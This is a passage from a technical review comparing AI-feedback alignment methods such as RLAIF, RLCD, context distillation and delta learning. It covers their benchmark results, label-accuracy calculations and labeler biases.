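| RLAIF | 6.12 | 9.39 | 5.13 | 8.32 |
| Context distillation | 3.58 | 5.45 | 0.04 | 4.15 |
| RLCD | 3.32 | 5.04 | −0.14 | 3.89 |
| DLMA | 1.92 | 4.69 | −1.11 | 3.25 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the gaps are very uneven. RLAIF barely improves on the starting model at 7B and does so modestly at 13B. Context distillation is far better than RLAIF, and RLCD improves on context distillation by only 0.18 to 0.41 points. With supervised fine-tuning alone, context distillation achieves 91% to 97% of RLCD's reduction in harm score from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the small gap between context distillation and RLCD may not be reliable.

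GPT-4's comparisons give roughly the same order if the baselines are ranked by how narrowly they lose to DLMA. On PKU-SafeRLHF at 7B, DLMA's wins exceed its losses by 48 points against RLAIF, 27 against context distillation and 18 against RLCD. The one exception on the safety datasets is HH-Harmless at 13B, where DLMA leads RLAIF by 38 points and context distillation by 39.

Liu and colleagues also compared DLMA with the teacher that context distillation trains a model to imitate, Llama 2 7B with the positive instruction in its prompt. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DLMA won 47% of comparisons and lost 18%. This 29-point lead is close to its 27-point lead over the distilled model. Context distillation therefore seems to have kept nearly all of the instruction's effect, and would need a better instruction or teacher to improve much further.

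### Helpfulness

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, context distillation was much less helpful than RLCD. Human raters scored RLCD higher, by 5.73 to 3.27 with LLaMA-7B data and by 5.72 to 3.28 with LLaMA-30B data, and GPT-4 evaluations also favored RLCD both times. RLAIF clearly lost to RLCD with 7B data but matched it with 30B data. In the 30B comparison, human raters scored RLCD at 4.51 and RLAIF at 4.49, and GPT-4 evaluations favored RLAIF 52.2% of the time. Since RLAIF matched RLCD, which easily beat context distillation, RLAIF was probably more helpful than context distillation with 30B data.

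In one test question, a user asked what Thomas Edison invented. With LLaMA-7B data, the context distillation policy answered "The light bulb." The RLAIF policy said only that Edison was an American inventor and businessman. The RLCD policy wrote a long paragraph covering the light bulb, the phonograph, the motion picture camera and more. On the helpfulness prompts, RLCD's answers were on average more than three times as long as context distillation's, which may account for part of RLCD's lead.

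Longer answers were not necessarily accurate. When a user wanted to get to the Gershwin Theatre in New York, the RLCD policy trained on LLaMA-7B data placed the theater at 47th Street and its entrance at 50th Street. The three policies trained on LLaMA-30B data gave three different addresses. A helpfulness win here means that a judge preferred an answer, which could still be wrong.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite order, with context distillation ahead of RLAIF. On HH-Helpful, DLMA led RLAIF by 34 points at 7B and 29 at 13B, but led context distillation by only 25 points at both sizes. RLCD again came closest to DLMA, trailing by 18 points at 7B and 21 at 13B. Context distillation may have done better here because Liu and colleagues' models had already learned to follow instructions, which probably gave it better answers to imitate. RLAIF may have done worse because its labeler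 was smaller than LLaMA-30B and had to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless answer, whereas Yang and colleagues asked only for the more helpful one.

On Yang and colleagues' harmlessness prompts, RLCD scored at least as well on helpfulness as both baselines. People gave it between 4.50 and 4.88, and GPT-4 preferred it in 55.3% to 71.0% of comparisons. This is some evidence that RLCD's gains in harmlessness did not come just from giving useless answers.

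### Story outlines and instruction following

RLCD had its worst result on story outlines. It beat RLAIF easily with LLaMA-7B data, but with LLaMA-30B data GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines 64.1% of the time. Human raters still slightly preferred RLCD's, at 4.76 to 4.24. GPT-4 and the human raters both preferred RLCD's outlines to context distillation's, whichever model generated the data.

When the larger model generated the training data, RLAIF improved but RLCD got worse. Both versions of the experiment compared RLCD with the same untrained LLaMA-7B, which provides a fixed baseline. Against it, RLCD's human score fell from 6.02 to 5.03 with the larger model's data, and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose RLCD fell from 76.0% to 55.7%. On helpfulness, GPT-4's preference for RLCD also fell, from 90.7% to 81.3%, though the human score hardly changed. These declines are surprising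 because a better model would be expected to produce better training data. Yang and colleagues used the same contrasting instructions for both model sizes, and suggest that a weaker contrast may suit larger models.

*Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (Katz-Samuels, Li et al., 2024) also compares RLAIF with RLCD, but on instruction following and chat quality, not harmlessness. Its own method, ECD, differs from RLCD despite the similar name. ECD starts with an instruction and a good answer, then makes the instruction harder. For example, it adds to "Give me 3 examples of sports" the requirement to list them in alphabetical order. The old answer, "Hockey, basketball, football", becomes the rejected one because it fails the new instruction.

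All three kinds of preference pairs were built from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote the answers. The policy, a Mistral 7B model that could already follow instructions, learned from the pairs through DPO rather than PPO. IFEval tests whether a model meets requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The starting model met every requirement in 45.1% of prompts. RLCD left this almost unchanged at 45.3%, RLAIF lowered it to 35.9%, and ECD raised it to 58.4%. RLCD therefore scored higher than RLAIF mainly because RLAIF made the model worse at meeting these requirements.

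FollowBench, which uses GPT-4 to check several kinds of requirements, gave the opposite order. The share of answers that met all requirements rose from 49.7% to 56.0% with RLAIF and to 50.7% with RLCD. On the remaining benchmarks, including two for chat quality, RLAIF and RLCD scored nearly the same. Neither method has a consistent advantage in these results.

A more important problem for RLCD is that Katz-Samuels and colleagues had trouble producing bad answers. Anthropic had already trained Claude 2 to be helpful and harmless, so when the researchers prompted it for an undesirable answer, it often gave one as good as usual or simply refused. A policy learns little from pairs that include such answers. Yang and colleagues used pretrained models without this training, and those models will insult a stranger if prompted to. Earlier in 2024, Liu and colleagues had argued that the negative answer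 only has to be *worse* than the positive one, so models with safety training can still produce useful pairs. That may be true of some models, but the contrast is likely to be smaller than in the original experiment.

### Newer comparisons of RLAIF and RLCD

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) contains the most informative newer comparison, covering policies of 2 to 32 billion parameters from three model families. It tests two versions of RLAIF, both with LLaMA-3.3-70B as the labeler. One follows the labeling procedure of Constitutional AI. In the other, the labeler reasons step by step before choosing, and judges each pair twice to offset any bias toward the answer in a particular position. GPT-4o compared each trained policy with its base model on 1,000 prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over five runs.

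| Policy | Task | RLAIF, Constitutional AI labeling | RLCD | RLAIF, improved labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Harmlessness | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemma 2B | Helpfulness | 85% | 87% | 86% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Harmlessness | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Helpfulness | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Harmlessness | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Helpfulness | 89% | 92% | 93% |

RLCD beats the first version of RLAIF in every row, as Yang and colleagues also found. Against the improved version, it loses in four of the six rows, ties in one and wins in one. On a third task, summarization, the improved RLAIF leads RLCD by 3 or 4 points at every size. Many of these gaps are small compared with the reported variation of 1 to 4 points around each average. The two versions of RLAIF differ only in how the labeler makes its choice, but this changes the harmlessness win rate by up to 5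 points. Whether RLCD beats RLAIF can therefore depend on the labeling procedure, even when the labeler is the same.

RLAIF also used a 70B model to label its pairs, while RLCD used only the base model, which wrote both answers. This difference makes RLCD's results look better, especially for the 2B policy, which matched RLAIF on harmlessness without the larger labeler. A curriculum that begins with contrastive pairs and ends with RLAIF pairs reached harmlessness win rates of 92% to 96%, higher than either method alone.

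Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, offer an explanation for why a better labeler would favor RLAIF. Ideally, a reward model would learn from a model's ordinary answers with correct labels. RLAIF uses ordinary answers, but some of its labels are wrong. RLCD's labels are more reliable, but its instructions change which answers appear in the data. Compared with ordinary sampling, a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x is over- or underrepresented by the factor

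[ P(y₁ | x, p+) × P(y₂ | x, p−) ] / [ P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x) ]

If the positive instruction makes y₁ four times as likely as usual and the negative one makes y₂ three times as likely, that pair has 12 times its normal weight in training, while many pairs of ordinary answers rarely appear. A more accurate labeler reduces RLAIF's problem but not RLCD's. The analysis slightly favors RLCD because it leaves out pairs in which the negative prompt produces the better answer.

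In *An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025) found that RLCD scored higher than RLAIF in every comparison, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on both harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4 and ten human annotators scored answers from LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B on a scale of 1 to 10. This is weak evidence, because Sun and colleagues don't report how many answers the judges scored. Their own method also averages 7.9 on harmlessness in the main results but 7.0 in a later test with the same 7B model, a difference larger than any gap between RLCD and RLAIF. They also wrote their own version of RLCD because, they said, no official code was available, although Yang and colleagues had released theirs.

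Other researchers have used RLAIF and RLCD to make training data for reward models, which is a narrower test than comparing finished policies. Shen and colleagues did this for question answering, general instructions and summarization. *West-of-N* (2024) includes the HH dataset and measures how often the reward models agree with human preferences they were not trained on. For HH, the RLCD pairs are those published by Yang and colleagues, while the RLAIF labels come from Google's PaLM 2 Bison, so any difference between the two could come from the models as well as the methods.

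### Who beat whom

The table lists the winner of each comparison of finished policies. "Narrowly" marks a small lead, such as an average human score below 5.00. Liu and colleagues' GPT-4 results are indirect because they are based on how each method did against DLMA.

| Study | Task | Model that made or labeled the data | Judge | RLCD or RLAIF? | RLCD or context distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
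| Yang and colleagues | Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | People | RLCD | Even |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | GPT-4 | RLCD | RLCD |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | People | RLCD, narrowly | RLCD, narrowly |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | GPT-4 | RLCD | RLCD |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | People and GPT-4 | RLCD | RLCD |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | People | Even | RLCD |
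| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | GPT-4 | RLAIF, narrowly | RLCD |
| Yang and colleagues | Story outlines | LLaMA-7B | People and GPT-4 | RLCD | RLCD |
| Yang and colleagues | Story outlines | LLaMA-30B | People | RLCD, narrowly | RLCD |
| Yang and colleagues | Story outlines | LLaMA-30B | GPT-4 | RLAIF | RLCD |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmlessness | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Cost model | RLCD | RLCD, narrowly |
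| Liu and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Llama 2 7B and 13B | GPT-4, indirectly | RLCD | RLCD |
| Katz-Samuels and colleagues | Instruction following (IFEval) | Claude 2 | Program | RLCD | Not tested |
| Katz-Samuels and colleagues | Instruction following (FollowBench) | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | RLAIF | Not tested |
| *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Constitutional AI labeling | Harmlessness and helpfulness | LLaMA-3.3-70B for RLAIF, the base model for RLCD | GPT-4o | RLCD, narrowly | Not tested |
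| *Curriculum-RLAIF*, improved labeling | Harmlessness | LLaMA-3.3-70B for RLAIF, the base model for RLCD | GPT-4o | Even at 2B; RLAIF, narrowly, at 8B and 32B | Not tested |
| *Curriculum-RLAIF*, improved labeling | Helpfulness | LLaMA-3.3-70B for RLAIF, the base model for RLCD | GPT-4o | RLCD, narrowly, at 2B; RLAIF, narrowly, at 8B and 32B | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness | LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B | People and GPT-4 | RLCD, narrowly | Not tested |

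## Label accuracy and the size of the labeling model

RLAIF did badly when LLaMA-7B labeled its pairs and nearly caught up with contrastive distillation when LLaMA-30B did. Yang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to cleaner labels. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good.
2. A weak labeler often ranks such a pair wrongly.
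3. Opposite prompts put the better answer first more reliably than the labeler does.
4. The gain in accuracy is worth more than the close pairs that opposite prompts mostly eliminate.

The last claim is needed because a classifier normally learns a lot from examples near the boundary between two classes. Yang and colleagues reply that such examples help only if their labels are right. If all four claims hold, RLCD's advantage should be largest with weak labelers and disappear as labelers improve.

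### How similar are two answers to one prompt?

In the training conversation about ruining someone's reputation, the user plans to make an insulting claim. Both RLAIF answers go along with it, one by suggesting a tweet and the other by suggesting more general wording. LLaMA-7B labeled them 0.42 and 0.58, and its preference was even weaker for about 60% of its pairs.

Weak preferences are poor evidence that two answers are similar, because a weak labeling model also produces them. LLaMA-30B's labels showed much stronger preferences, even though its answer pairs also came from a single prompt.

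Liu and colleagues ran a better test, an ablation of DLMA, their scored version of contrastive distillation. They trained one version on answer pairs from a single prompt and compared it on PKU-SafeRLHF with the normal version, which uses opposite prompts. The normal version won 53% of comparisons and lost 24%. Against a version that kept the opposite prompts but removed the score, it won 30% and lost 17%. The difference between the answers therefore mattered more than the scoring.

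Using a better prompt for both answers doesn't have the same effect as using contrasting prompts. Yang and colleagues tried a version of RLAIF in which both answers came from RLCD's positive prompt. GPT-4 still judged RLCD better in 81.2% of harmlessness comparisons, only slightly less often than against ordinary RLAIF.

### The calculation

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues calculate how often each method's labels would be right in a simplified setting. Every answer has a true quality, and the qualities of answers to one prompt vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The labeler estimates each answer's quality with a random error, whose standard deviation is also 1, and picks the answer with the higher estimate.

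When the labeler's errors have the same spread as the true differences between answers, RLAIF's labels are right 75% of the time. A label is wrong only if the error favors the worse answer and is larger than the true difference. The error favors the worse answer half the time. Because the spreads are equal, it is larger than the true difference in half of those cases, so a quarter of the labels are wrong.

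RLCD has no labeler, so its accuracy depends only on d, the gap in average quality between answers to the positive and the negative prompt. The difference between two such answers has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The general formulas are

RLAIF accuracy = 1 − arctan(s) / π

RLCD accuracy = Φ(d / √2)

where s is the labeler's error relative to the spread of the answers, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With d = 0, RLCD's labels are coin tosses. With d = 1 they are right 76% of the time, and with d = 3, 98%.

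The table shows how large d must be for RLCD to match labelers of different quality. The last column covers only close pairs, whose true qualities differ by at most 0.2.

| Labeler error (s) | RLAIF accuracy | Break-even d, all pairs | Break-even d, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.48 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Halving the labeler's error from 1 to 0.5 raises the break-even gap from 0.95 to 1.48. The same contrasting phrases can therefore produce clearly more accurate labels than a weak labeler but less accurate labels than a good one.

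RLCD can label close pairs more accurately than RLAIF, even though its labels don't depend on what the answers say. In Yang and colleagues' simulation with d = 3, RLCD labeled 57.4% of close pairs correctly and RLAIF 52.8%. This is possible because, when the positive prompt usually gives the better answer, its answer is also narrowly better more often than narrowly worse. If the two answers differ in quality by x, the probability that RLCD's label is right is sigmoid(d × x).

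The drawback is that RLCD's data contains very few close pairs. Under the same assumptions, they make up about 11% of RLAIF's data but only 1% of RLCD's at d = 3. The calculation doesn't measure how much worse a preference model is when trained without them.

RLCD's advantage may not shrink with model size. RLAIF's accuracy depends on the ratio of labeler error to answer spread, and Yang and colleagues expect both to fall in larger models. RLAIF catches up only if error falls faster than spread. If they fell by the same proportion, RLAIF's labels would be no more accurate, but RLCD's would improve because the same d would be larger relative to the spread.

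### Measured accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. They first trained a held-out reward model on human labels and counted how often it agreed with each method's training labels. Then they tested the RLAIF and RLCD preference models on 2,000 human-labeled pairs.

| Method | Harmlessness: training labels | Harmlessness: preference model | Helpfulness: training labels | Helpfulness: preference model |
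|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B data | 44% | 35.6% | 56% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B data | 54% | 52.4% | 68% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 46% | 45.7% | 66% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B data | 60% | 55.9% | 74% | 66.7% |

RLCD is ahead in every comparison, which supports the claim that opposite prompts order pairs more reliably than these labelers do. But its labels are still often wrong. Taken at face value, its accuracies of 54% to 74% correspond to values of d between 0.14 and 0.91, all below the break-even point of 0.95. RLCD is ahead despite this because the labelers were much less accurate than the calculation assumes. On helpfulness, RLAIF's label accuracy implies a labeler error of about 5 times the answer spread for LLaMA-7B and 1.8 times for LLaMA-30B. The true accuracy of both methods is probably somewhat higher, since mistakes by the held-out reward model pull measured accuracy toward 50%.

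RLCD's lead in label accuracy narrowed as expected on helpfulness, from 12 points with 7B data to 8 with 30B data, but grew on harmlessness from 10 points to 14. Yet the RLAIF policy came much closer to the RLCD policy on harmlessness too, so label accuracy can't fully explain why the policies came closer.

The helpfulness figures also suggest how much RLCD loses by having fewer close pairs. With 30B data, its labels were 8 points more accurate than RLAIF's, but its preference model was only 0.5 points more accurate on the human-labeled pairs. With 7B data, its labels were 12 points more accurate and its preference model about 4 points more accurate. These smaller leads would be expected if RLCD's preference models were trained on easy pairs and then tested on harder ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two accuracy measures use different pairs and different standards.

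### Why small labelers did worse than chance

RLAIF's harmlessness labels agreed with the held-out reward model less than half the time, so the labeler must have consistently favored answers that people considered more harmful. In the formula above, random labeling error can lower accuracy only toward 50%, not below it. Sampling error on a test of this size is one or two percentage points, and the 7B preference model was 14 points below chance.

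Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some of the labeling principles also include helpfulness as a criterion, which can conflict with harmlessness. Small pretrained models may also react to individual words. When asked which answer is "less harmful", such a model may pick the more harmful one because the question contains the word "harmful". Finally, the human labels could have errors or biases, which is plausible given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers.

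Consistent labeling errors do more damage than random ones. A preference model trained on tens of thousands of pairs can partly average out random errors, but it learns consistent ones as if they were part of the task. This may be why the 7B preference model, at 35.6%, did worse than the labels it learned from. Rounding the labels to 0 and 1 didn't help. GPT-4 preferred RLCD to this version of RLAIF in 85.3% of harmlessness comparisons.

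Adding worked examples to the labeling prompt raised the 30B preference model's accuracy to 57.0%, but the 7B model reached only 40.6%. *Constitutional AI* had found a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues interpret its results as showing that labeling harmlessness better than chance required both worked examples and a model well above 10 billion parameters. The test in *Constitutional AI* was also easier, because it used only answers that people had rated as extremely harmful or not harmful at all.

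A preference model can produce a safer policy even when it matches human labels less often than chance. This happened with the 30B version of RLAIF, whose policy received an average harmlessness score of 0.98 from the held-out reward model, compared with 0.26 for the untrained model and 1.28 for RLCD. Accuracy on human-labeled pairs is therefore at best a rough guide to what the policy will learn.

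### Labeling the same pairs in two ways

RLCD and RLAIF differ in both their answers and their labels. To separate the effects of these differences, Yang and colleagues built RLCD-Rescore, which keeps RLCD's answers but has the RLAIF labeler rank them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred ordinary RLCD to RLCD-Rescore.

| Data from | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
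|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 54.6% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

This comparison is the clearest evidence for the label argument because only the labels differ. LLaMA-7B was much better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart afterward. With LLaMA-30B, on harmlessness and helpfulness, labeling answers by the prompt that produced them worked about as well as having the model judge them afterward. On story outlines, the model's judgments worked better.

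The results also count against part of the original explanation, that LLaMA-7B labeled poorly mainly because the answers were too similar. If that were true, LLaMA-7B should have labeled pairs from opposite prompts more accurately. But RLCD beat the rescored version by about as much as it beat ordinary RLAIF. The small labeler seems to have been bad at the task even when the pairs were easier.

### Larger and newer labelers

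Liu and colleagues tested labelers on two sets of answer pairs: the original PKU-SafeRLHF data and pairs their own models generated from opposite prompts. In text-based labeling, the model receives both answers and generates text naming the better one, while probability-based labeling uses DLMA's score. The table shows how often the labels agreed with GPT-4 and with people.

| Labeler | Original pairs: GPT-4 / people | Pairs from opposite prompts: GPT-4 / people |
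|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, text | 51.8% / 52.2% | 55.5% / 56.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, text | 55.6% / 53.9% | 56.5% / 60.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, text | 64.8% / 62.3% | 64.9% / 66.2% |
| GPT-4, text | – / 85.2% | – / 87.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, probability | 53.8% / 51.0% | 77.4% / 79.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, probability | 54.4% / 53.6% | 81.6% / 80.4% |

Text-based labeling improves slowly with model size. On the pairs from opposite prompts, a model ten times larger agreed with GPT-4 only about 9 points more often. The text-based labelers also did barely better on those pairs than on the original ones, which fits the rescoring results.

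Probability-based labeling looks far better, since the 7B model beats the 70B model by more than 12 points. Some of this advantage may come from the prompts, because most of the scores were above zero and so only confirmed the order the prompts had already set. The table doesn't show how accurate that order would be on its own, so it's hard to tell how much the score adds. The score does carry some information, since on PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the answer to the positive prompt in 35% of pairs with scores from 0 to 10 and in 80% of pairs with scores above 30.

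Larger models also label more accurately on other tasks. Lee and colleagues found that agreement with people's preferences between summaries fell from 78.0% with the largest PaLM 2 model to 62.7% with the smallest. *Constitutional AI* reported that larger pretrained models did better on multiple-choice questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and projected that models above 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human feedback.

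Newer small models are better labelers than the LLaMA models of 2023, although the tests aren't directly comparable. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, to label pairs of dialogue answers. Its labels matched those of the 30-billion-parameter version 62.4% of the time. On summaries, the 30B version's labels matched those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 78.1% of the time. Two models can give the same wrong label, so accuracy by human standards could be lower.

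If labelers keep improving, label accuracy becomes a weaker reason to prefer RLCD. This is consistent with *Curriculum-RLAIF*, where RLAIF slightly outperformed RLCD when it used a 70B labeler with an improved procedure. Opposite prompts may still help make the two answers more different, regardless of how they are labeled.

### Labels from model size

Recent open models use another way to label pairs without reading the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) take the preferred answer from one model and the rejected answer from a smaller model of the same family. The label depends on which model wrote the answer, much as RLCD's label depends on which prompt produced it. They argue that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it could write itself.

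In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. The original recipe samples answers from strong models of up to 72 billion parameters and uses GPT-4o to rank the answers. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected.

| Training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
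|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, labeled by model size | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The labels based on size agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of these pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead brought no overall gain.

The preferred answer still has to be better on average. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the score fell to 63.2 instead.

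Geng and colleagues also tested whether wide gaps in quality between preferred and rejected answers are harmful, which matters for RLCD because it loses close pairs. They built 21 datasets from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off without getting worse. The two datasets that made the policy worse had narrow gaps, with a 72B model's answers preferred to those of a 32B or 14B model. They suspect that training on these pairs pushed the policy away from answers better than its own.

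Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that widening the gap between the models that write the preferred and rejected answers can keep helping. They trained an 8B model on mathematical reasoning, always taking the rejected answers from the same 3B model and the preferred ones from increasingly strong models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores kept rising.

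They also varied whether the final answers in each pair were correct. All four combinations, including wrong answers preferred to right ones, improved the average mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual order, right over wrong, did best. A wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning, so the labels that preferred wrong answers may still have been right about overall quality. Even so, the result suggests that a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge how useful the data are.

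Geng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why noisy labels can work. They study logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, with a student that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Let a₀, a_c and a_r measure how closely the student, the preferred teacher and the rejected teacher match the correct classifier, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for guessing. Training helps if

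(a_c − a_r) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap

The left side grows with the difference between the teachers. The overlap measures how much learning from that difference would reinforce the student's existing mistakes. With many dimensions and unrelated teachers, the overlap is usually close to zero, so a student that is right 80% of the time can learn from teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. Assuming unrelated mistakes is less safe for RLCD and RLAIF when a model generates its own training data, because its answers and labels may reflect the same gaps in what it knows.

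*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, applies this approach at a larger scale. Training the model further to imitate the available answers no longer improved it, so its developers paired those answers with much worse ones and trained with DPO. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses one of these datasets, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reasoning and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected reasoning. At first, DPO made the new model less accurate. Its developers had not seen this in a conventional model, so they suspected the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. DPO improved the model once they switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between those parts.

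### When the label gives itself away

A label that depends on an answer's source has a weakness that label accuracy doesn't capture. The preference model can learn to recognize the source instead of judging the answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this risk. Take a superficial feature such as bullet points. If it appears in a share p_c of the preferred model's answers and p_r of the rejected model's, the accuracy of guessing the label from that feature alone is

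accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Suppose 30% of answers to the positive prompt open with "Sorry", but only 5% of answers to the negative prompt do. This word alone would then predict the label 62.5% of the time. RLCD's 30B harmlessness labels agreed with the held-out reward model only 60% of the time, so "Sorry" would predict the label better than harmlessness does. More data wouldn't help, because every new batch would have the same imbalance. Yang and colleagues had this problem with polite openings.

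Curci and colleagues found strong clues of this kind in pairs labeled by model size. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a dataset that used many models and a judge, the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. Answers from two Olmo 2 models differed little in length, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote them. On grade-school math problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text separated preferred from rejected answers with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another (chance is 50%).

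Training on such pairs worked badly. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points from the original judged dataset, but lost an average of 0.1 points when trained on datasets that each came from just two models. During training, the policies became very good at telling preferred from rejected answers but did not improve on the benchmarks. Unjudged answers from nine models worked better than the average two-model dataset for three of the four policies tested, though the gains were well below those from the judged data.

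These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged datasets using just two models, including when they trained a 7B Olmo 2 model. The two studies used different policies, answer-writing models and training settings, and neither explains the disagreement. Curci and colleagues didn't remove individual clues to see whether performance recovered, so their evidence for the cause is indirect. Their main comparison also changes both the number of models and the use of a judge.

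RLCD's answer pairs should be less likely to contain a consistent clue, such as length, than pairs from two different models, because one model writes both answers from similarly worded prompts. The 16 pairs of harmlessness phrases also add some variety, but helpfulness has only one pair, which makes such a clue more likely.

Another way to limit such clues is to make the two answers nearly identical except for their quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) introduced CLAIR, in which a model makes small improvements to an answer and the revision is preferred to the original. This is like keeping the drafts from Constitutional AI's supervised stage and using them as rejected answers. Among four comparable preference datasets, CLAIR's produced the largest improvement when used to train Llama 3 8B. CLAIR requires a model that can reliably improve answers,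 which is a different skill from ranking them.

### Correcting biased labels with a few human ones

Having people label a small part of the data also removed much of RLCD's advantage over RLAIF with a bad labeler. When Yang and colleagues mixed 20% human-labeled pairs into the 7B data for both methods, GPT-4's preference for RLCD over RLAIF fell from 84.8% to 68.9% on harmlessness and from 85.4% to 55.8% on helpfulness.

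Simply mixing the two kinds of label leaves the AI labeler's bias in the rest of the data. Xia and colleagues instead use the human-labeled pairs to estimate the bias and subtract it. An AI labeler also labels those pairs, and the DPO loss becomes

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The average covers only the pairs with both labels. If the AI labels match the human labels on all of them, the correction is zero. If the AI labeler tends to pick longer answers, for example, the correction reduces the reward for length across the whole dataset. The weight w adjusts for differences between the answers in the human-labeled set and those in the larger one.

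A more accurate AI labeler needs fewer human labels to correct it. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the part that depends on the human data grows with √(ν/n), where ν is how often the AI labeler disagrees with people and n is the number of human-labeled pairs. Cutting disagreement from 40% to 20% therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep this part of the error the same.

In their main test on Anthropic's HH dialogues, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the human labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. They compared the trained policies' answers with the answers people had preferred in the original dataset. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 55.3% of comparisons, the corrected version won 67.1%, and DPO with all the correct labels won 68.0%. However, random flips don't reproduce the consistent bias that pushed LLaMA-7B's harmlessness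 labels below chance.

A second test is closer to that problem because the mistakes came from a real labeler, Qwen3-1.7B. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% for training entirely on the better labels. Qwen3-30B provided those better labels in place of human labelers and also judged the finished policies. The result shows that the method can move a policy toward a chosen standard, but it doesn't show how many human labels are needed to fix a labeler that is wrong about harm.

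## Whether the comparisons isolate the source of feedback

Many things besides the feedback can make one policy beat another. A fair test of feedback changes only its source, such as a labeler's choice or a pair of opposite prompts, and keeps the starting model, other prompts, training data, compute, learning algorithm and tuning effort the same.

Each method should get an equally thorough search for its own best settings, because a KL penalty that suits one may be too weak for another. Equal data is a harder condition for RLCD, which gets its labels by changing the answers. Only RLCD-Rescore, in which the RLAIF labeler ranks RLCD's own answers, meets it strictly. A looser standard counts writing and labeling the answers as part of the method and keeps every later step the same. This is enough for a developer choosing a method, but it can't show whether better answers or better labels made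 the difference.

The table applies these conditions to the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

| Condition | RLCD and RLAIF | RLCD and context distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Same |
| Conversations | Same | Same |
| Instructions | Similar meaning | Same positive prompts |
| Training answers | Two per conversation, from different prompts | Two per conversation for RLCD, one for context distillation |
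| Algorithm | Preference model and PPO for both | Preference model and PPO for RLCD, SFT for context distillation |
| Tuning | Same search for both | Search for RLCD, default settings for context distillation |
| Computing power | RLAIF has an extra labeling step | RLCD needs much more |

The comparison of RLCD with RLAIF comes close to meeting the looser standard, but the comparison with context distillation doesn't, because the data, algorithm and tuning all differ.

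### How faithful the RLAIF baseline is

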